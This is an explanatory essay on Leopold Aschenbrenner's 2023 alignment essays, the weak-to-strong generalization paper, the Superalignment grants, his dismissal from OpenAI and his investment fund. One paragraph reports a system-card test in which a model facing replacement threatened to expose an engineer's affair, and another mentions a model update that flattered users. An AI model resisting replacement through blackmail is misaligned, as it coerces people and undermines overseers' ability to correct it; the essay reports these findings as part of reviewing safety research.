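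Geoffrey Miller, another commenter, agreed with about 80% of the essay but not with its premise that alignment is solvable. He argued that people, companies and countries want incompatible things, so no AI can be aligned with all of them, and that hoping otherwise encourages companies to rush ahead. Aschenbrenner's definition of alignment avoids much of this objection because it only requires an AI to do what its operator wants, even if the operator wants to fill the world with paperclips. He treats misuse as a separate problem that "police AIs" could help with. But the conflicts Miller described would remain, and each party to them would have a more powerful tool.

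Evan Gaensbauer pointed out that alignment research that uses machine learning often makes AI more capable as well. RLHF, for example, helped turn language models into products that millions of people wanted to use. Denise Melchin asked what a convinced reader should do. Aschenbrenner calls for a huge effort but doesn't say what most readers could do to help. Under the forum copy of *Want to win the AGI race?*, a commenter called Agrippa objected to the talk of an arms race with China, saying that such talk had "a very bad track record" with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner appears not to have replied in either thread.

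### The essays against the events of 2025 and 2026

The field has grown, but slowly by the standard he set. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety, twice Aschenbrenner's figure. Even if the wider machine learning field hadn't grown at all, it would still have more than 160 people for each safety researcher. His complaint that too few people work on safety has therefore held up. His hope that the field would attract a large share of the best talent as the world recognized the problem has so far come true only in part.

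The claim that doubts about alignment would block releases has held up less well. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the update made the model flatter users too much, but it went back to the previous version within days. The release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is a better test. *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a fictional scenario in which the model was about to be replaced and the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

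Anthropic published this result and released the model anyway. It did add stricter safeguards, but for a different reason, to stop people from using the model to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. So far, "probably not" has been an acceptable answer to whether an AI will go haywire. Aschenbrenner could reply that he meant systems far beyond human supervision, and that the public hasn't yet reacted to AI as it did to Covid in March 2020. But he also predicted that companies wouldn't be able to deploy a model throughout the economy without reliable guardrails, and they are already selling models whose guardrails sometimes fail.

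State laws support his expectation that politicians would start to care, but not his expectation that they would demand proof of safety. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days ("New York RAISE Act", The Paypers, November 2026). It doesn't require developers to convince anyone that a model is aligned before releasing it. The law does fit his prediction that governments would copy what companies had first done voluntarily, since several companies had published such frameworks before any state required them.

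His proposal for independent monitoring has held up best. The auditor he named, ARC Evals, is now the nonprofit METR, which has evaluated several of OpenAI's models before release. Anthropic's "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026) and OpenAI's "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026) describe arrangements that place outside evaluators inside the companies, which is closer inspection than he asked for in 2023. But he also wanted a binding promise not to deploy a model that failed, and access alone doesn't let the evaluators enforce one.

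The American lead over China, which made it easier to recommend both speed and caution, has shrunk. The best Chinese models now trail the best released American models by months. American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so the real gap may be larger. But if it is only a few months, a company that delayed a model for half a year to fix its alignment could lose the lead, and Aschenbrenner doesn't say in the essays whether it should delay anyway.

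## What did the blog carry after its author joined OpenAI, and what replaced it?

The blog's two entries from Aschenbrenner's time at OpenAI point to a research paper and a funding program, and neither is an essay. He wrote his spring 2023 essays as "I", but he introduces the program with "We're launching $10M in grants", where "we" means OpenAI.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) has twelve authors. It lists ten of them, including Aschenbrenner, as primary authors and describes the work as a joint project of a group within the Superalignment team. The first author listed is Collin Burns, whose earlier method Aschenbrenner had praised in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*. The paper addresses the problem Aschenbrenner had described on the blog, but it doesn't show which parts of the work were his.

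### Can a weak model teach a stronger one?

Aschenbrenner's essay had imagined a future GPT-7 whose plans and code nobody could check. The paper uses almost the same example, a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. The researchers had no superhuman model to test, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the superhuman AI.

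They first trained the small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples, mistakes included. Next they trained the large model, the student, on those flawed labels. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, which showed how well it could do with perfect supervision. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − weak supervisor's score) ÷ (score with correct answers − weak supervisor's score)

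Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of questions right and the large model gets 90% right when it learns from correct answers. A student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.5, or 50%. A student that merely copies its supervisor has a PGR of zero.

The hope was that the large model could already do the task after its earlier training on huge amounts of text, so the labels only had to specify which task to do. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the earlier training took about ten million times as much computing power for the largest as for the smallest.

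| Task | PGR with ordinary training on weak labels | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, on ethics, common sense and other subjects | Above 20% even across very large gaps in size, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles (find the best move) | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but above 40% in some cases where the gap was small | Going through models of intermediate size |
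| Reward modeling (predict which chatbot answer people prefer) | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Training the student on relevant text before giving it the weak labels |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every case. The most striking improvement came on the language questions, where a change to the training objective raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest student and the smallest supervisor. In simplified form, the student minimized

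(1 − α) × error against the weak label + α × error against its own best guess

where α sets how much the student trusts itself. The second term lets a student that is fairly sure of an answer stick to it when the supervisor disagrees. It resembles the part of Burns's 2022 formula that penalized probabilities close to 0.5. With this method, GPT-4 learned from a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 and performed almost as well as GPT-3.5.

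The poor result on reward modeling matters more for safety, because reward modeling is the task closest to how companies align chatbots. In RLHF, a reward model learns from people's ratings and then guides the chatbot's training. If a student recovers only a tenth of the gap on this task, ordinary RLHF will probably work badly once the raters are much weaker than the model. Burns and colleagues draw the same conclusion, which supports what Aschenbrenner had argued in March.

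Students also picked up their supervisors' mistakes. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it began to fit the errors. On the language tasks, stopping training at peak accuracy would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that peak requires correct answers, which nobody will have for questions beyond human ability. Encouragingly, larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones.

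Jan Kulveit had asked on the EA Forum whether success on current models would prove much about superhuman ones. The paper gives two reasons why it might not. A superhuman model will probably have learned a lot about how people think, so it could easily come to give the answer a human rater would give instead of the true one. GPT-4 has not learned nearly as much about the mistakes of a small model. GPT-4 was also trained on plenty of text by people who can do these tasks, while no such text exists for abilities that no human has. Both differences make the experiment easier than the real problem. None of the methods worked on every task, and the paper doesn't recommend any of them for real systems.

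PGR is an average, so a student with a PGR of 80% could still fail on the rare illegal plan that Aschenbrenner worried about. The students also had no reason to deceive, so the experiment provides little evidence about a model that hides the right answer.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) clarifies when the method can work. It derives upper and lower limits on the student's errors and finds that the main constraints are the quality of the supervisor and the training objective. The supervisor must be accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Too much training on weak labels hurts the student's performance, as it did in OpenAI's experiments. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its supervisor by at least the amount by which the two disagree. This would be useful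 if the assumptions hold, because researchers can measure disagreement without knowing the correct answers, but the assumptions would be hard to check in the cases that matter most.

### The Superalignment Fast Grants

OpenAI announced the grants together with the paper in December 2023, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The $10 million was for technical research on aligning superhuman systems, including weak-to-strong generalization, interpretability and scalable oversight. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no previous experience in alignment and had until 18 February 2024 to apply.

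These terms were meant to draw in machine-learning researchers from outside the field, which fit Aschenbrenner's complaint that too few capable people worked on the problem. The name recalls Fast Grants, the program for COVID-19 research that Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, helped start in 2020. The sum would have paid for five projects at $2 million each, far less than the billions Aschenbrenner had asked for in his reply to Cowen.

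The Superalignment team dissolved in May 2024, three months after the deadline, before it could build on the program. The recipients worked elsewhere, so their research didn't depend on the team, but Aschenbrenner never posted a follow-up on the blog about what they found.

### The dismissal and the last two entries

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. According to a Fortune profile, the company said it fired him for leaking internal information, while he said the "leak" was a brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. He said the document was about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI, and that sharing it this way was normal practice at the company at the time.

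Aschenbrenner believed OpenAI really fired him over an earlier memo that called its security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its models or its most important algorithms. OpenAI replied that the concerns he had raised "did not lead to his separation" and that it disagreed with many of his later claims. Both sides agree that he shared something with outsiders, but they dispute whether this was a serious breach and whether OpenAI would have fired him for it without the memo. The public statements aren't enough to settle either question.

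He published *Situational Awareness* two months later, on a site of its own. Some former colleagues suspected he had prepared it while still at OpenAI, and one recalled a company-wide talk in which he previewed its themes. The talk shows that he had the ideas by then, but not that he had begun writing. On the old blog he posted only two links, one to the series, with the line "virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI", and one to his four-and-a-half-hour interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

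He was also writing for different readers. He had written the blog partly for friends, while investors and national security officials passed around *Situational Awareness*. A specialist in AI governance told *Fortune* that its ideas were already common wisdom inside the leading labs and that Aschenbrenner's achievement was to make them easy to follow.

### What changed between 2023 and 2024?

Aschenbrenner changed his mind most clearly about automation. In March 2023 he doubted that AI would take over all work, including scientific research. In *Situational Awareness* he calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expects it to automate AI research soon afterward. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he predicted that models would be as smart as the best experts by 2027 or 2028 and would work like remote colleagues who take on a project, write a draft and ask for feedback.

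Part of his case was that the computing power used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold every two years. By his rough figures, GPT-4's cluster drew 10 megawatts in 2022. If the trend continued, the largest cluster would draw 1 gigawatt in 2026 and 10 gigawatts in 2028, his best guess for the scale at which AGI would arrive. By 2030 it would need more than a fifth of US electricity production. The trend doesn't predict what models trained on these clusters will be able to do.

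He filled that gap with what he called "unhobbling", or removing the limits that keep a smart model from being useful. GPT-4 could reason for a few hundred tokens (pieces of words) before it answered, which he compared to a person thinking for about three minutes. A model that could use millions of tokens without getting stuck could do the equivalent of months of thinking. He guessed that developing this ability would take between six months and three years. OpenAI released o1, an early model trained to reason at length, that September, so models moved in the direction he predicted but began slightly sooner than he guessed.

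Aschenbrenner dates the change to 2023, when, he told Patel, AGI stopped being "this theoretical, abstract thing" for him and he could see the path to it. He has kept to roughly the same timetable since. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that he repeated a near-term forecast to his investors on 24 November 2026. His belief in a rapid jump from human-level AI to something far beyond it had not changed.

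His view of the danger is harder to compare, but it changed mostly in emphasis. In 2023 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within 20 years at about 5%. In *Situational Awareness* he says that he is "not a doomer" and that misaligned superintelligence is probably not the biggest risk from AI. He worries more about new weapons of mass destruction, ruinous wars and dictatorships that AI could make permanent. But he had already compared AGI to a weapon in his reply to Cowen, and he still warns that a failure of alignment could be catastrophic.

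But his old estimate of the risk can't simply carry over, because it allowed for the possibility that full automation would never happen, and by 2024 he thought it was probably close. If nothing else had changed, his estimate should have gone up. But he also became more hopeful about solving alignment. In *Situational Awareness* he expects the companies to muddle through by having AI systems do the alignment research, a plan that had worried him in 2023, provided that the people in charge are extremely competent.

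He also changed his mind about who should be in charge. His 2023 essays relied on private money and voluntary audits. A year later he wrote that "no startup can handle superintelligence" and predicted that the US government would have its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028, modeled on the Manhattan Project. He argued that a company can't protect its secrets from a foreign intelligence service, a concern he had raised in his OpenAI memo, and that it shouldn't control a decisive weapon. But outside auditors would find it much harder to inspect a secret government project than the companies in his earlier proposal.

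Aschenbrenner still wanted the free world to reach AGI before China. But he had become much less confident that America's lead was safe, because he thought Chinese spies could erase it by stealing the work of American labs. *Situational Awareness* also partly answers how a country in a race can take time for safety, a question the 2023 essays left open. He argues that if America had a comfortable lead, it could give up some of that lead to get safety right. Protecting the labs from theft would therefore serve safety as well as military purposes. This argument offers little guidance if America has already lost its lead.

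### Critics, backers and the fund

Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund, also called Situational Awareness, at the same time as the essays. Many people who worried about existential risk saw this as a betrayal. "They basically think he sold out," a former OpenAI governance researcher told Fortune. Another former researcher said Aschenbrenner either no longer thought the risk was a big deal or was "arguably being disingenuous". Others thought talk of a race with China would help cause one. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had overlapped with him at OpenAI, admired the essays but feared that people who wanted to speed up AI whatever the consequences would use them, regardless of what Aschenbrenner believed.

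Aschenbrenner's friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, defended the fund as a "theory of change", arguing that people in finance would listen to Aschenbrenner if he bet his own money on his forecasts. Some safety researchers agreed with most of Aschenbrenner's predictions and were glad that more people would hear them.

The texts don't support the claim that he gave up on safety. *Situational Awareness* has a long chapter on alignment, and he already wanted to beat China before he had a fund to promote. The objection to the fund itself is stronger. A former strategist in effective altruism argued that the fund was large enough to be "meaningfully providing capital" to AI. This argument applies more to investments in private companies that are raising funds than to shares bought from other investors on the stock market, which bring a company no money directly.

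His use of the pandemic shows why critics thought he was making a sales pitch. In 2023 he cited COVID-19 to argue that society would wake up to AI and demand safety. In *Situational Awareness* he also uses the pandemic as an example of what a few people can do when they see a shock coming before everyone else, writing, "All I could do is buy masks and short the market."

The blog helped Aschenbrenner find a backer. According to Fortune, Nat Friedman, an investor and former chief executive of GitHub, contacted him after reading one of his posts in 2023. Fortune doesn't identify the post, but it was most likely one of the three AI essays, though Friedman could have read an older post that year. Patrick Collison, another early investor, had reportedly met Aschenbrenner at a dinner in 2021. The two men, with John Collison, Daniel Gross and others, invested roughly $225 million in his fund, according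 to *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The fund nearly collapsed in July 2026, when AI stocks it had bought with borrowed money fell sharply. It lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year through September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. In mid-November it managed more than $10 billion, including a stake in Anthropic estimated at $5 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.
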